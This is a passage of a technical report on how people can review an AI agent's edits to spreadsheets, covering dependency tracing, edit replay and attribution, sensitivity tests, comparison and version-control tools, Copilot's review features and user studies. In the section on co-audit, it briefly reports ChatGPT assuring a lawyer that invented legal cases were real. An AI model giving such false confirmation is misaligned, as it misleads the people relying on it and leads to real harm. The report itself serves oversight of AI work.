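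A change to one cell doesn't always affect the cells its arrows point to. As Sestoft explains in *A Spreadsheet Core Implementation in C#* (2006), a formula such as `=IF(G1<>0,G2,G3)` depends statically on all three cells because its text refers to them. In any one calculation, it depends dynamically on only G1 and either G2 or G3. A program that reads formulas finds the static dependents, which include cells that an edit could have affected but didn't, so the spreadsheet must be recalculated to find which values changed.

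The graph can be very large. *Efficient and Compact Spreadsheet Formula Graphs* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes real workbooks in which one cell had up to 300,000 dependents and a simple search for them took up to 49 seconds. The paper's method makes the graph smaller by storing one arrow for a whole block of formulas. In the forecast, the yearly sums share one R1C1 formula, so a single arrow from B2:E6 to F2:F6 can replace five. Searching the compressed graph was up to 632 times as fast as using a commercial spreadsheet program.

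### From an edit to the results it moved

With the graph, a program can trace the effects of an agent's edits as follows:

1. List the direct changes, after matching the rows of the two versions.
2. Follow the arrows from each changed cell and collect its dependents. For deleted cells, use the old version's graph, because the new one has no arrows from them.
3. Recalculate both versions with the same program.
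4. List every dependent whose value differs, with its old value, its new value and the edits that lead to it.
5. If several edits lead to the same result, apply them one at a time to find out which of them moved it.

In the forecast, the new costs affect profit and margin. The constant in F4 affects the total, revenue, profit and margin. West's quarters affect only West's yearly sum. Either the costs or F4 could therefore have changed the margin, and the reviewer has to decide between them in the fifth step.

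A large workbook may have thousands of changed values, so the list should start with the final results. *Data Debugging* (Barowy, Gochev and Berger) defines these as charts and formulas that no other formula uses. By this definition, the original forecast has one final result, the margin. The new version also has West's yearly sum, because no formula uses it, which is a clue to the missing range. The definition leaves out profit because the margin formula uses it, so users should also be able to name the results they care about.

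### Replaying the agent's edits

The table shows the forecast after each edit on its own, after all of them, and after a repair to the total's range.

| Edits applied to the original | Total | Costs | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,480 | 1,184 | 296 | 20.0% |
| West's row only | 1,480 | 1,184 | 296 | 20.0% |
| Constant in F4 only | 1,480 | 1,184 | 296 | 20.0% |
| New costs only | 1,480 | 1,258 | 222 | 15.0% |
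| All three | 1,480 | 1,258 | 222 | 15.0% |
| All three, with the range repaired | 1,600 | 1,258 | 342 | 21.4% |

The costs account for the whole fall of five percentage points, which makes the omission harder to notice. But adding a region with sales of 120 should have raised the margin, and the replay shows no effect from it. A reviewer should check edits with no effect as well as those with a large effect.

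### Why the order of the edits matters

Once somebody repairs the range, both West and the costs affect the margin. The share of the margin's change attributed to each then depends on which change is applied first.

| Order | Effect of West | Effect of costs | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, then costs | +6.000 points | −4.625 points | +1.375 points |
| Costs, then West | +6.375 points | −5.000 points | +1.375 points |
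| Average | +6.1875 points | −4.8125 points | +1.375 points |

The costs rise by 74 in both cases, but 74 is 4.625% of revenue when West is already included and 5% when it isn't. Testing each edit alone against the original avoids choosing an order, but it gives +6 and −5, which leaves 0.375 points of the change unexplained. Averaging each edit's effect over all possible orders gives its Shapley value. *Profit and loss attribution* (2023), which compares these methods for insurers, says that averaging is preferable in theory because it explains the whole change and doesn't depend on the order.

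The order can matter much more than this. Suppose the agent had typed 280 into F4 and also raised East's third quarter from 70 to 90. If a program replays the sales change first, the total rises by 20, and the constant in F4 then lowers it by 20. In the opposite order, neither edit changes the total. The changes add up to zero either way, but a reviewer who saw only the second order would have no reason to suspect a fault.

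Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, use the same average to separate the effect of a changed formula from that of changed data. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the old and new formulas, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ the old and new inputs, the formula's share is

½[*f*₂(*x*₁) − *f*₁(*x*₁)] + ½[*f*₂(*x*₂) − *f*₁(*x*₂)].

Suppose costs were a formula, and an agent changed it from 80% to 85% of revenue while revenue rose from 1,480 to 1,600. Costs would rise by 176, from 1,184 to 1,360. The formula change adds 74 at the old revenue and 80 at the new revenue, so its share of the increase is the average, 77. The other 99 comes from the higher revenue.

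Averaging over every order soon takes a lot of computation. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) examines this problem in banks' forecasts of credit losses. With *k* changes, the exact method needs up to 2^*k* − 2 extra versions of the model, which is 6 for three changes and over a million for twenty. Keeping related changes together in the order reduces this number. Twenty changes in five groups of four need at most 1,150 extra versions, although each change's share can differ from its share without grouping.

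Each of these intermediate versions also has to run and make sense. In the forecast, a program can't extend the total to `=SUM(F2:F7)` before it inserts West's row, because the total is still in F7 and would include itself. The program has to treat the new row and the longer range as one change.

A reviewer can learn most of what matters by replaying the edits in one order and then in reverse. If an edit's effect differs greatly between the two orders, it interacts with another edit, and the reviewer should check them together. Reviewers usually don't need each edit's exact share of the change in the result, though a bank that has to explain its forecast to a regulator may.

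### Testing whether a result responds

*When, why and how to test spreadsheets* (2008) distinguishes reviewing a spreadsheet (reading it for errors) from testing it (running it with known inputs). *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) points out that testing is difficult because the right answer may be unknown. It suggests that tests work best after a change, because the tester can rerun old cases and check whether any values changed that shouldn't have.

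To find the agent's faults, the tester needs to do the opposite and check whether a value changes when it should. They don't need to know the correct total, only that adding 10 sales to any quarter should raise it by 10.

| Input raised by 10 | Change in the total, old version | Change in the total, new version |
|---|---|---|
| North's first quarter | +10 | +10 |
| East's first quarter | +10 | 0 |
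| Coast's first quarter | +10 | +10 |
| West's first quarter | No such row | 0 |

This test finds both faults. A program can detect the East fault without knowing what the workbook is for, because changing East changed the total in the old version and no longer does. West has no old version to compare with, but changing it leaves the total the same, while changing its neighbour Coast does not. The size of the change matters too. If a total rose by 20 when a quarter rose by 10, the formula would probably be counting that quarter twice.

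Testing one cell per formula block could easily miss F4. A program that tested every quarter in the new version would find that eight of the 24 don't affect the total. It could get the same answer faster by checking the graph for a path from each quarter to the total, but a path doesn't guarantee that a change will affect the total. For example, a formula along the path might multiply the value by zero.

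A result can be correct even if it doesn't change when an input does. The input may belong to an unused branch of an IF formula, or the formula may return only the largest regional figure. Rounding can also hide the effect. If the total were `=ROUND(SUM(F2:F7),-2)`, which rounds to the nearest hundred, adding 10 to one quarter's figure would leave the total at 1,600, while adding 100 would raise it to 1,700. The tester should try a larger change before concluding that the link is missing.

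These tests should run on a copy of the workbook. *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008) warns that people often overwrite the original inputs during an analysis, and recommends storing both the inputs and the results beforehand. Large models may be slow to test. In *A Typical Model Audit Approach* (2007), some models took several hours to recalculate, so auditors changed only a handful of key inputs.

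A workbook can also contain permanent checks. *Self-Checks In Spreadsheets* (2010) describes an analyst who adds a new loan to a financial model and sees red warnings appear because other schedules no longer add up. It argues that such checks are most useful for catching omissions during a change, and that anyone who finds a fault should add a check for it before fixing it.

The check needs a range that doesn't have the same weakness as the formula it tests. In the original forecast, `=SUM(B2:E6)-F7` compares the quarters with the total. After the agent's edits it would still show zero, because its range would also leave out West. But `=SUM(B:E)-F7`, placed outside columns B to E, adds up every row in them, including West. Excel would change F7 to F8 after the insertion, and the check would show the missing sales of 120.

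### Ranking changes by their effect

If an agent has changed hundreds of cells, the reviewer has to decide which to read first. CheckCell, an Excel add-in by Barowy, Gochev and Berger (2014), helps find typing errors by ranking typed data by its effect on a workbook's results. In one example, a student's exam grade of 87 is mistyped as 78. A search for extreme values misses the error because 78 is an ordinary grade, but the error changes the student's result from a pass to a fail.

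For each range that a formula uses, CheckCell creates about 2,700 substitute ranges by drawing values at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the formula for each one. To test a value, it uses only the substitutes that leave that value out, which in a long range is about 37% of them, or 1,000. If the workbook's actual result lies outside the middle 95% of the results from those substitutes, CheckCell flags the value as either very important or wrong. It ranks the flagged values by the size of their effect and gives more weight to formulas that draw on many inputs.

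The researchers tested CheckCell on 61 real workbooks. They planted one typing error at a time, modelled on the mistakes of 946 people who retyped text from images, and simulated a user who checked every flagged cell. In the 2,836 runs they analysed, CheckCell found 12.1% of the errors, and on average only 8.0% of the cells it flagged were the planted error. A standard search for extreme values found more of the errors (15.8%), but a smaller share of the cells it flagged were the planted error (5.9%).

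Both rates are low partly because most of the typing errors barely affected any result. For errors that scored at least 0.5 on the researchers' 0-to-1 scale of effect, CheckCell's precision rose to 20.0%, compared with 3.7% for the standard search. The simulated user had to check only 3.6% of the inputs on average. But this user recognised every error it saw, and real people might not.

Barowy and colleagues also ran CheckCell on a well-known workbook by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff about government debt and growth. It flagged Norway's growth of 10.2%. The figure was genuine, but it came from a single year and had as much weight in an average as Canada's 23 years. Other economists had already found this problem by hand, along with a range that left out five countries. CheckCell can't detect an omission like that because it never flags an input that no formula uses.

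Ranking by effect would also work for an agent's edits. A comparison program has an easier task than CheckCell because it has the old contents, so it can restore one old value or formula at a time and measure how much the results change. This also works for single cells such as the costs, which CheckCell can't test because there is no range from which to draw substitutes. The 8.0% is weak evidence of how well such a ranking would perform, because the experiment covered typing errors in data, not changes to formulas.

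In the forecast, this ranking would put the new costs first and both faults last, because the faults have an effect of zero. The program should therefore move some edits up the list regardless of their effect, such as a constant that replaces a formula or a new sum that no formula uses.

### When the recalculated numbers mislead

Tracing depends on up-to-date values, and a workbook file may not contain them. A program that edits a file without recalculating it can leave old results, or none, beside the new inputs. If the agent changed the costs this way, the stored margin might still be 20.0%, and a comparison of stored values would show no effect. Excel marks stale values with a strikethrough in manual mode, according to Microsoft's *Stale Value Formatting*, but that helps only someone who has the workbook open. A comparison program needs recalculated values, and ClosedXML's *Formula calculation*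 describes a library that can return either these or the stored ones. The program should recalculate the old version too, because otherwise it may attribute a difference to the agent's edit when the old result was already out of date.

Some values change without any edit. Each time Excel recalculates a workbook, it recalculates volatile functions and all their dependents. NOW returns a new time and RAND a new random number, so any result that uses them can differ between the two versions. A program can find these results by recalculating the old version twice and comparing the values. It should also search for TODAY, because recalculating twice on the same day returns the same date. Replacing these functions with the same fixed values in both copies lets the program compare the rest of the calculation.

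INDIRECT, which is also volatile, turns text into a reference. A program that reads formulas may therefore miss the link, and Excel doesn't adjust the text when a row moves. If revenue were `=INDIRECT("Forecast!F7")`, it would show West's 120 after the insertion, though the graph might contain no arrow from the Forecast sheet to revenue. A program should therefore compare every value after recalculation, not only those of known dependents. If a value changed without a path from any edit, the change needs an explanation, such as INDIRECT, another volatile function or a macro.

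Links to other workbooks can also explain such a change. If a linked price file changed between the two calculations, the results will differ even if the agent did not edit any prices. The program should use the same copy of the price file for both versions.

Following the arrows in a circular reference leads back to the starting cell, so the program has to record which cells it has visited. If a model uses a loop on purpose, two calculations can converge on slightly different values. An edit can also create a loop without changing a formula. In an example from Sestoft, cell D1 contains `=IF(A1>0,42,D1)`. This works while A1 is positive, but if an agent changes A1 to zero, D1 depends on itself.

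Recalculation can also change the last digits of a number, for example when two programs add the same values in a different order. A comparison program therefore needs a tolerance, but one that is too large can hide important changes. Suppose the Summary sheet has a cell with `=IF(B4>=0.15,"Pass","Fail")`. With costs of 1,258, the margin is exactly 15% and the cell shows "Pass". If costs rise by 1, the margin falls to 14.93% and the cell shows "Fail". A program that ignores changes of less than 1% would leave out both the costs and the margin. The tolerance should be just large enough to exclude differences in calculation, and the program should report every change in a text result, even if a tiny change in a number caused it.

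## What comparison tools, version histories and AI assistants show

A program that matched rows, translated references, checked the borders of each range and recalculated the results would find both of the agent's faults. Available tools do only part of this. Some compare two files, others record edits as people make them, and an AI assistant may mark its own changes on the grid. They leave out different things, so the right choice depends on what the reviewer needs to see.

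### Microsoft Spreadsheet Compare

Spreadsheet Compare is a separate program that Microsoft includes with some editions of Office. According to Microsoft's *Basic tasks in Spreadsheet Compare*, the user picks an older and a newer file and ticks the kinds of differences to look for, such as formulas, macros or cell formats. The program shows the two versions side by side, colours the changed cells by kind of change, and lists the differences below. It also compares hidden sheets.

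In Microsoft's example, the older workbook has fourth-quarter results that were not final, and the newer one has the final figures in E2:E5. The program fills these cells with green, its colour for entered values. The new figures change the results of the formulas in F2:F4 and E6:F6, so those cells get a blue-green fill, the colour for changed calculated values. F5 has a new result partly because somebody corrected its formula to `=SUM(B5:E5)`. The old formula added up only B5:D5, leaving out the fourth quarter. Microsoft calls the correction "the more important reason" for the new result and leaves F5 out of its list of blue-green cells, but doesn't name F5's colour.

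The colours distinguish new inputs from the results they affect, which a plain list of changed cells does not do, but they don't show which change caused which result. F5 has a new result because of both a new figure and a longer range, and a colour can't show how much each contributed. In the forecast, profit and margin should both turn blue-green, but the reviewer would still have to work out that the costs had changed them.

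Spreadsheet Compare can report F5 because somebody repaired that cell, but nobody repaired the forecast's total. Microsoft suggests using the program to look for "manually-entered (instead of calculated) totals, or broken formulas", but its instructions don't describe a check for a range that leaves out a new row. They also don't explain how the program marks a formula that has been replaced by a constant, as in F4.

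The evidence on inserted rows is contradictory. In a 2018 Microsoft forum thread, *How smart is Compare Files aka Spreadsheet Compare?*, bgx vsp asked whether Spreadsheet Compare would highlight only an inserted row or everything after it too. The accepted answer was that it depends on the options but "in general it shows both". Macedo, Moreira and colleagues report in *Get Your Spreadsheets Under (Version) Control* that the program sometimes mistakes inserted rows for changed values. When it does recognise an inserted row, it adds the row to the list of changes but doesn't mark it on the sheet. Anyone who plans to rely on the program would be wise to test it first by inserting a row in a copy of their own workbook.

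Many Excel users don't have Spreadsheet Compare. According to Microsoft's basic guide, it comes only with the Professional Plus editions of Office 2013, 2016 and 2019 and with Microsoft 365 Apps for enterprise, a subscription for organisations. In November 2026, Microsoft's *See detailed changes between workbooks by using Spreadsheet Compare* listed only the enterprise subscription. The same page explains how to see changed macro code line by line, with the old lines in red and the new ones in yellow.

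The program also only displays differences. Wichita State University's *Excel*, a guide for staff, says users can't accept or reject a change or save a combined file. They can export the list of differences to a workbook, but they have to correct the original by hand. A reviewer who has found the constant in F4 would have to open the forecast and retype the formula.

### Comparing cells by position

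Ablebits' *How to Compare Two Sheets in Excel* describes a commercial add-in that can match rows by their contents, match them by a key column, or compare each cell with the one at the same address. Ablebits recommends comparing by address for sheets with the same layout and size, such as balance sheets.

By default the add-in compares only values, so in the forecast it would miss F4, which shows 280 in both versions. Ablebits explains that the add-in ignores formulas because different formulas can return the same value. That is a good reason for someone reviewing an agent's work to tick "Show differences in formulas" before starting.

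Unlike Spreadsheet Compare, the add-in lets users copy a differing cell from one sheet to the other, insert a missing row, or dismiss a difference. A reviewer could restore East's yearly sum this way. Ablebits warns that Excel adjusts relative references in a copied formula, so a formula copied to a different row may no longer do the same thing. It also warns that if a reviewer uses the add-in's buttons and then deletes something from the table, neither the add-in's Undo button nor Excel's can recover it.

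The add-in compares one pair of sheets at a time. It can't process sheets with merged cells, and Ablebits advises against using it on sheets with volatile functions. It also skips hidden rows and columns by default, so it could miss an agent's edits there.

A user without any special software can compare formulas by position too. In bgx vsp's thread, another user suggests putting this formula on a spare sheet and copying it across:

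`=IF(FORMULATEXT(Sheet1!A1)=FORMULATEXT(Sheet2!A1), "", "Different Formula")`

FORMULATEXT returns a cell's formula as text, or an error if the cell has no formula. Excel would show an error for F4 and nothing for F3 and F5. But it also shows an error when both cells hold constants, so the reviewer would have to notice that F4 differs from the cells around it in the column. Inserting a row causes the same problem for this method as for any other comparison by address.

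### Meerkerk's test of ten tools

In 2019 Meerkerk published a test of ten comparison tools, including Spreadsheet Compare, Ablebits' add-in and the online service xltrail. The test used a small workbook with various known changes and two versions of a very large workbook. The table counts the tools that fully supported each feature.

| Feature | Tools out of ten |
|---|---|
| Changed values | 7 |
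| Changed formulas | 6 |
| Inserted rows and columns | 3 |
| Changed defined names | 3 |
| Changed macro code | 3 |
| Inserted sheets | 2 |
| Newly hidden sheets | 1 |
| Newly hidden rows and columns | 0 |
| Changed charts | 0 |

Spreadsheet Compare had the widest coverage and was the only tool to detect hidden sheets. It is unclear whether it was one of the three tools that recognised inserted rows, because Meerkerk's results table includes it but the accompanying text lists Ablebits' add-in instead.

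One online tool, CloudyExcel, aligned the cells of the small workbook so badly that it reported almost all of them as changed. Meerkerk notes that simply comparing cells by address would have done better. A tool that advertises row matching can therefore produce more false alarms than one without it if it matches the rows badly.

The large workbook had 202 sheets and about 890,000 formulas. Spreadsheet Compare took over ten minutes, gave no clear sign of progress, and then stopped responding properly. xlCompare crashed, and xltrail never finished. Synkronizer, an Excel add-in, worked best, but only after Meerkerk switched off automatic calculation.

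Meerkerk concluded that no tool could produce a complete list of the differences between two workbooks. He was building a competing tool, CompareXL, so he had a reason to look for weaknesses, though he published the criteria and the results for each tool. The makers may have fixed some of these faults since 2019, so the table is now more useful as a list of things to check than as a ranking.

### Excel's Show Changes pane

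Excel logs edits while people work, so its Show Changes pane can show who made each edit and in what order, which a comparison of two files can't. As of November 2026, Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook* describes a list of edits, newest first, with the person, time, location in the workbook and previous value for each. The list goes back 365 days, and users can narrow it to a sheet, a range or a single cell. Excel puts a bulk edit on one card, which users can open to see each change.

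Office Watch, a site about Microsoft Office, adds that the pane shows both the old and the new formula. This makes it a good way to find overwritten formulas. For F4, a complete entry would show that `=SUM(B4:E4)` had become 280.

Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel* warns that previous values can be missing from change entries when someone has edited the workbook with code or an add-in. The agent in the forecast works through Excel's programming interface, so its entry for F4 might show only the new constant, which a reviewer could mistake for an ordinary typed figure.

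The log records edits but not the recalculations they cause. MrExcel's *Excel 2024* (2024) gives the example of typing a new value in B5. Formulas in many other cells recalculate, but Excel logs only the change to B5. For the forecast, the log would include the new costs but not the lower margin or the total.

Microsoft also lists changes that the pane leaves out, including formatting, charts, PivotTables (Excel's summary tables), filters and hidden cells. If an agent hid a row, the pane would not show that change.

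Users can accidentally lose the whole log. Excel may clear it when someone edits the workbook in an older version, uses a feature the log doesn't support, or uploads or replaces the file. The pane could therefore be empty if an assistant returns a finished workbook for the user to upload, as Claude's web version did in tests by Yen and colleagues. A user can also clear the log for everyone in Excel on the web.

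Excel's Version History keeps earlier versions of the whole workbook, which users can open or restore. Resetting the Changes pane does not delete them. Reviewers may find Version History most useful for saving a copy of the workbook from before the agent's edits, which they can then compare with the edited workbook in a comparison tool.

### Google Sheets and version control

Google Sheets has long kept versions automatically. Macedo and colleagues, whose account dates from 2018 or later, describe a list of versions beside the sheet, each labelled with its editors' names. When a user selects a version, Google shows the sheet in grey and tints each edited cell in its editor's colour. If people make several changes in a short time, Google may combine them into one version. Macedo and colleagues don't mention any display of the old formula or of the results that changed. Google may have changed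 these features since they wrote.

Programmers use version control systems such as Git to save versions of their code, develop alternatives side by side and combine them later. Macedo and colleagues built SheetGit, an add-in that offers the same for Excel. It saves versions automatically and displays them as a tree, with a separate branch for each user. To compare two versions, the user drags a slider, and SheetGit highlights the differences one at a time. It also generates a summary of each version, listing new cell values, inserted rows, deleted columns and changed colours.

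If two branches contain different values for the same cell, SheetGit asks the user to choose. In one example, a cell held 86.7 when the branches split. One branch changed it to 26.0 and the other to 65.0, so the tool showed both. It combines changes to different cells automatically, which is convenient but doesn't prevent a total in one branch from leaving out a row added in the other.

The researchers tested SheetGit in a study of 18 first-year computer science students. Half used SheetGit and half used Excel with Spreadsheet Compare. Each student worked on a workbook of grades and another of income from Enron's markets. The first task was to find and correct an error introduced in a recent version. The second was to combine two versions that had diverged.

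SheetGit users were much faster at the second task on both workbooks, and differences that large would be very unlikely if the tools were equally good (*p* = 0.001 and 0.004). The differences for finding and correcting the error could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.68 and 0.12). The number of mistakes the students made on the tasks did not differ significantly either.

The first task is closer to what a reviewer of an agent's edits does, so the study gives little reason to prefer a slider to a full list of differences. The researchers suggest that Spreadsheet Compare had an advantage because it shows all the differences at once and there were few versions to compare. But with only nine people in each group, the study may have been too small to detect a real benefit. On the Enron workbook, SheetGit's users were faster on the first task by almost 0.8 standard deviations, which would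 be a large effect if it held up.

Some SheetGit users found the error and corrected it in the old version where it first appeared, so their new version lacked all later changes. Similarly, a reviewer who restores the workbook from before an agent's edits to recover one formula could also lose the agent's correct edits.

Two other products from the same period used Git or worked with it. XLTools stored the workbook's versions in a local Git repository, but Macedo and colleagues report that it compared only values, one sheet at a time. It would probably have missed F4. It also marked new values in red, which was confusing in sheets that already used red.

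xltrail made a new version whenever a file in a watched folder changed. In Meerkerk's test it recognised changed values, formulas, inserted rows and macro code, the best coverage of any version control product there. That was version 2.5.0, so a buyer should check what the current one does. Neither account mentions a check for ranges that fail to grow.

### Copilot in Excel

Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant. As of November 2026, Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* describes three modes. In edit mode, the default, Copilot changes the workbook directly while the user watches, and the user can interrupt it with a Stop button. In plan mode, it first writes a plan, which the user reviews and confirms. In chat mode, it answers questions without changing anything. The page does not mention an approval step before each edit.

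Microsoft also writes that users are "in control of everything that's modified". This is a marketing claim, and the page documents only that users can approve a plan and stop the work.

If a plan had listed a new row for West but no change to the total, a careful reader could have spotted that fault in the forecast and asked for the total to be updated. A plan would not have helped with the edit to F4, because a plan is unlikely to include a change that nobody asked for.

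In October 2026 Microsoft announced a data-cleaning skill that proposes corrections, such as removing extra spaces or duplicate values, and lets the user select which ones to apply. Releasebot's *Excel Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints Microsoft's monthly announcements, doesn't mention the same choice for general formula edits.

While Copilot works, it highlights its changes on the grid and marks the changed sheets with a green tab. According to Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)*, these marks last only for one Copilot turn, meaning its work on a single request. Microsoft says this is to avoid clutter, but it also means the marks are gone when the workbook is ready for a reviewer to check.

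The problem may be worse when the user isn't watching. In November 2026 Microsoft announced that iPhone users can leave Copilot working on a workbook and get a notification when it has finished. Releasebot's reprint of the announcement doesn't mention whether any highlights remain.

After that, the reviewer has to rely on Show Changes. *What is New in Excel for May 2026* (2026), a forum copy of Microsoft's announcement, describes a Copilot icon on the card for each edit made with Copilot in Excel for the web. In November, Microsoft began grouping Copilot's edits into summary cards for people who test new features on Windows. Its claim that the cards let users "feel confident in the result" is also marketing. The announcement doesn't explain how Excel forms the groups, so a card might hide an exception, as CompareXL's entries can.

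Users can also ask Copilot what it did. As of September 2026, Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* suggests asking, "What changes has Copilot made to this workbook?" Copilot answers from the change history, so it can't report edits that Excel didn't log. The entries in the pane are better evidence than Copilot's summary of them.

Users can reverse an edit with Excel's undo command or by restoring an earlier version. Microsoft recommended both in a help page from early 2026, and advised care with sensitive or shared files. In August it announced that Copilot could also help undo specific edits or restore formulas. That would be the right way to fix F4 because it would keep West and the new costs, but the announcement gives no figures for its reliability. Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips* suggests the simpler precaution of turning off automatic saving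 and trying the changes before saving them.

In July 2026 Microsoft announced inline citations, which link a Copilot response to the content behind it. They should make it easier to check an answer about the workbook's numbers, but the announcement doesn't describe a link from an edited cell to the reason for the edit or to the results the edit changed.

Excel's new error cards have a similar limit. Since November 2026, users on Windows can hover over an error such as `#REF!` to see what it means and how to fix it. Neither fault in the forecast produces an error, so no card would appear.

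### Trying out an assistant

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer Claude in Excel, ChatGPT for Excel and Gemini in Sheets. Their review features may differ from Copilot's, and a description from last year may be out of date, since Copilot gained several of its features between April and November 2026. Excel's Show Changes pane may also lack the previous values for edits made by an assistant that runs as an add-in.

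A small trial is the quickest way to find out. It takes a few minutes and, unlike a feature list, covers the user's own edition of Excel. The user gives the assistant a copy of the original forecast and asks it to add West below Coast and change the costs. If the assistant offers a plan, the user checks whether the plan mentions the total. When the assistant has finished, the user closes and reopens the workbook and looks for any marks that remain. The user then has the assistant replace a formula with a constant, and tries to get the old formula back without losing the other edits.

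### The tools against five questions

In the table, "unknown" means the makers' descriptions and the published tests don't answer the question. "Not checked" means the table contains no claims about the product. The entries for Google Sheets and SheetGit are based on Macedo and colleagues' account, and the entry for xltrail is based mainly on Meerkerk's 2019 test.

| Tool | Changed formulas? | Ranges that failed to grow? | Propagated values with their cause? | Inserted rows without false alarms? | Who or what made the edit? |
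|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet Compare | Yes | Unknown | Values, but no documented cause | Accounts conflict | No |
| Ablebits, by address | Only if the user ticks the option | Unknown | Values, but no documented cause | No | No |
| Excel's Show Changes | Yes, but the old formula may be missing | No | No | Logs the insertion; false alarms unknown | Yes, with a Copilot icon on the web since May 2026 |
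| Google Sheets version history | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Names the person |
| SheetGit | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Lists the row; false alarms unknown | Names the person |
| xltrail | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Detects the row; false alarms unknown | Unknown |
| Copilot's highlights | Marks changes until the turn ends; detail unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Marks Copilot's edits until the turn ends |
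| Claude in Excel, ChatGPT for Excel, Gemini in Sheets | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

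## Presenting AI changes so that reviewers notice them

A comparison can list every change and still fail if the reviewer overlooks an important one. Its designer has to choose whether to mark changes on the grid or list them separately, whether to show values or formulas, and whether to give each cell or each block of formulas its own entry. Reviewers can also check the finished workbook or approve each of the agent's steps. Researchers have studied parts of all these choices, but they have more often asked whether people liked a display than counted the faults they found using it.

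### Values or formulas

The grid hides formulas, so displaying them might help people find errors. Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996) tested this in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* by asking 113 MBA students to find eight planted errors in a one-page spreadsheet. Two groups worked on paper and two on screen. In each pair, one group could refer to the formulas and the other saw only the numbers. A fifth group had a printout with each formula in small type under its result.

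The students found only about half of the errors. Those who could refer to the formulas did no better than those with only the numbers, and the special printout didn't help people find errors either. Students with a printed spreadsheet found more errors than those with only a screen, but they took longer.

A reviewer of an agent's edits still needs to see the formulas, because the number in F4 is right and only its formula is missing. But the experiment suggests that showing people the formulas is not enough. The total's formula looks fine until the reader compares it with something else, such as the row its range leaves out. The students had only one version of the spreadsheet, so the experiment doesn't show how well people do when they can see the old formula beside the new one.

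The special printout may have helped in one way, as students who used it seemed to mark fewer correct cells as errors. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test would provide. If it is right, showing a formula beside its value could save reviewers some time on false alarms.

### One entry per formula block

Calculation View, the pane that Sarkar and colleagues built, lists formulas by block. To find the blocks, it groups all cells with the same R1C1 formula. It starts at the top left cell of a group, extends the block to the right as far as it can, and then extends it downwards. After the agent's edits, column F of the forecast would have three entries:

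- `F2:F3 = SUM(B2:E2)`
- `F5:F7 = SUM(B5:E5)`
- `F8 = SUM(F2:F6)`

An attentive reader could find both faults here, because the first two entries skip F4 and the total stops at F6 although the block above it continues to F7. But the pane hides constants by default to make the formulas easier to see, so it would not list the 280. A display of changes should always show a constant that has replaced a formula.

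The debugging part of the experiment used faults similar to the agent's. Each sheet had one formula overwritten with a constant and one copying error that wrongly included or left out a row or column. With the pane, the 22 participants completed these tasks about 41% faster, saving a median of 20 seconds. Less experienced users gained about as much as experienced ones. Participants also reported less mental effort, particularly less frustration.

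This is the most relevant evidence for listing formulas by block, but Sarkar and colleagues reported how long participants took, not how many of the faults they found. The participants also had two advantages over someone reviewing an agent's work. They knew which two kinds of fault to look for, and they understood the sheets because they had just built similar ones.

### Marks on the grid or a list

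In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) describe PISTA, an AI agent for Excel that pauses after each step so the user can check its work. They first gave an early prototype to eight people, who used it to work out what a food warehouse needed to reorder. At each step, the prototype described the change in words and highlighted every cell it affected.

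All eight participants found it useful to be able to correct a single step, and they generally liked following the agent's work. But they found the highlighting overwhelming, and it didn't show the logic behind the new values. They could click on a cell to read its formula, but this was impractical across a large range. Two of them suggested that the tool display the formulas, references and dependencies itself.

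Sabouri and colleagues therefore propose a "semantic diff", which shows the operation behind a change instead of every cell it affected. For copied formulas, it shows one entry per formula block, with an explanation.

Marks also show only what has changed, a weakness the eight-person study did not examine. They would not draw attention to the forecast's total, because the agent did not edit it and its value did not change. A list can include an entry for a change that should have happened but didn't.

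Marks are still the quickest way to show where a change is, and a display can combine them with a view of the formula. PISTA highlights the range for the current step and shows the formula in a panel beside the grid. Marks should also stay visible until the review is over, unlike Copilot's highlights, which disappear after each turn.

### Explaining generated formulas

A group at Microsoft Research introduced the term "co-audit" for tools that help people check an AI system's output. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle in which the user writes a request, the system responds, and the user checks the response against what they wanted. The user may find that the response is right, that it is wrong, or that the request itself was a mistake. For example, someone who sees the forecast's margin fall to 15.0% may realise that they gave the agent the wrong figure for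 costs.

The paper lists ten design principles from a one-day workshop and the discussions after it. The researchers did not test them as a set. One principle is to direct the user's attention to the most likely errors. Another is that checking should be worth the time it takes, because otherwise people will stop doing it.

They also advise against relying on a language model to check itself. Their example is a lawyer who used ChatGPT to write a legal document, and the document contained invented cases. When the lawyer asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT said they were. The lawyer submitted the document, and the judge imposed a fine.

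One co-audit tool translates generated code back into plain words. If a user asks for average monthly sales, the system may write code that divides each sales figure by 12. The tool displays this as "Column sales divided by 12". A user whose figures cover only nine months can spot the mistake without reading any code.

A description of a calculation can sound right even when the calculation is wrong in a few rows. In *ColDeco*, Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks for a column of people's initials. The description says the calculation takes the first letter of the first, middle and last names, but anyone without a middle name gets an empty cell.

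ColDeco, an Excel add-in, gives the user two ways to find errors in a calculation. It groups the rows by how the calculation behaved and shows one row from each group, so the rows with no result stand out. It can also split the calculation into helper columns, each with one intermediate result. In an example where some people have no middle name, the helper columns show that the calculation fails when it looks for the first letter of the missing name.

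To test the add-in, 24 people each checked four generated columns. Two columns were correct, and two had faults that affected a few rows. Each person had the helper columns for half the tasks and up to seven minutes per task.

| Generated column | Right verdict | Wrong verdict or out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (48 attempts) | 43 | 5 |
| Faulty (48 attempts) | 20 | 28 |

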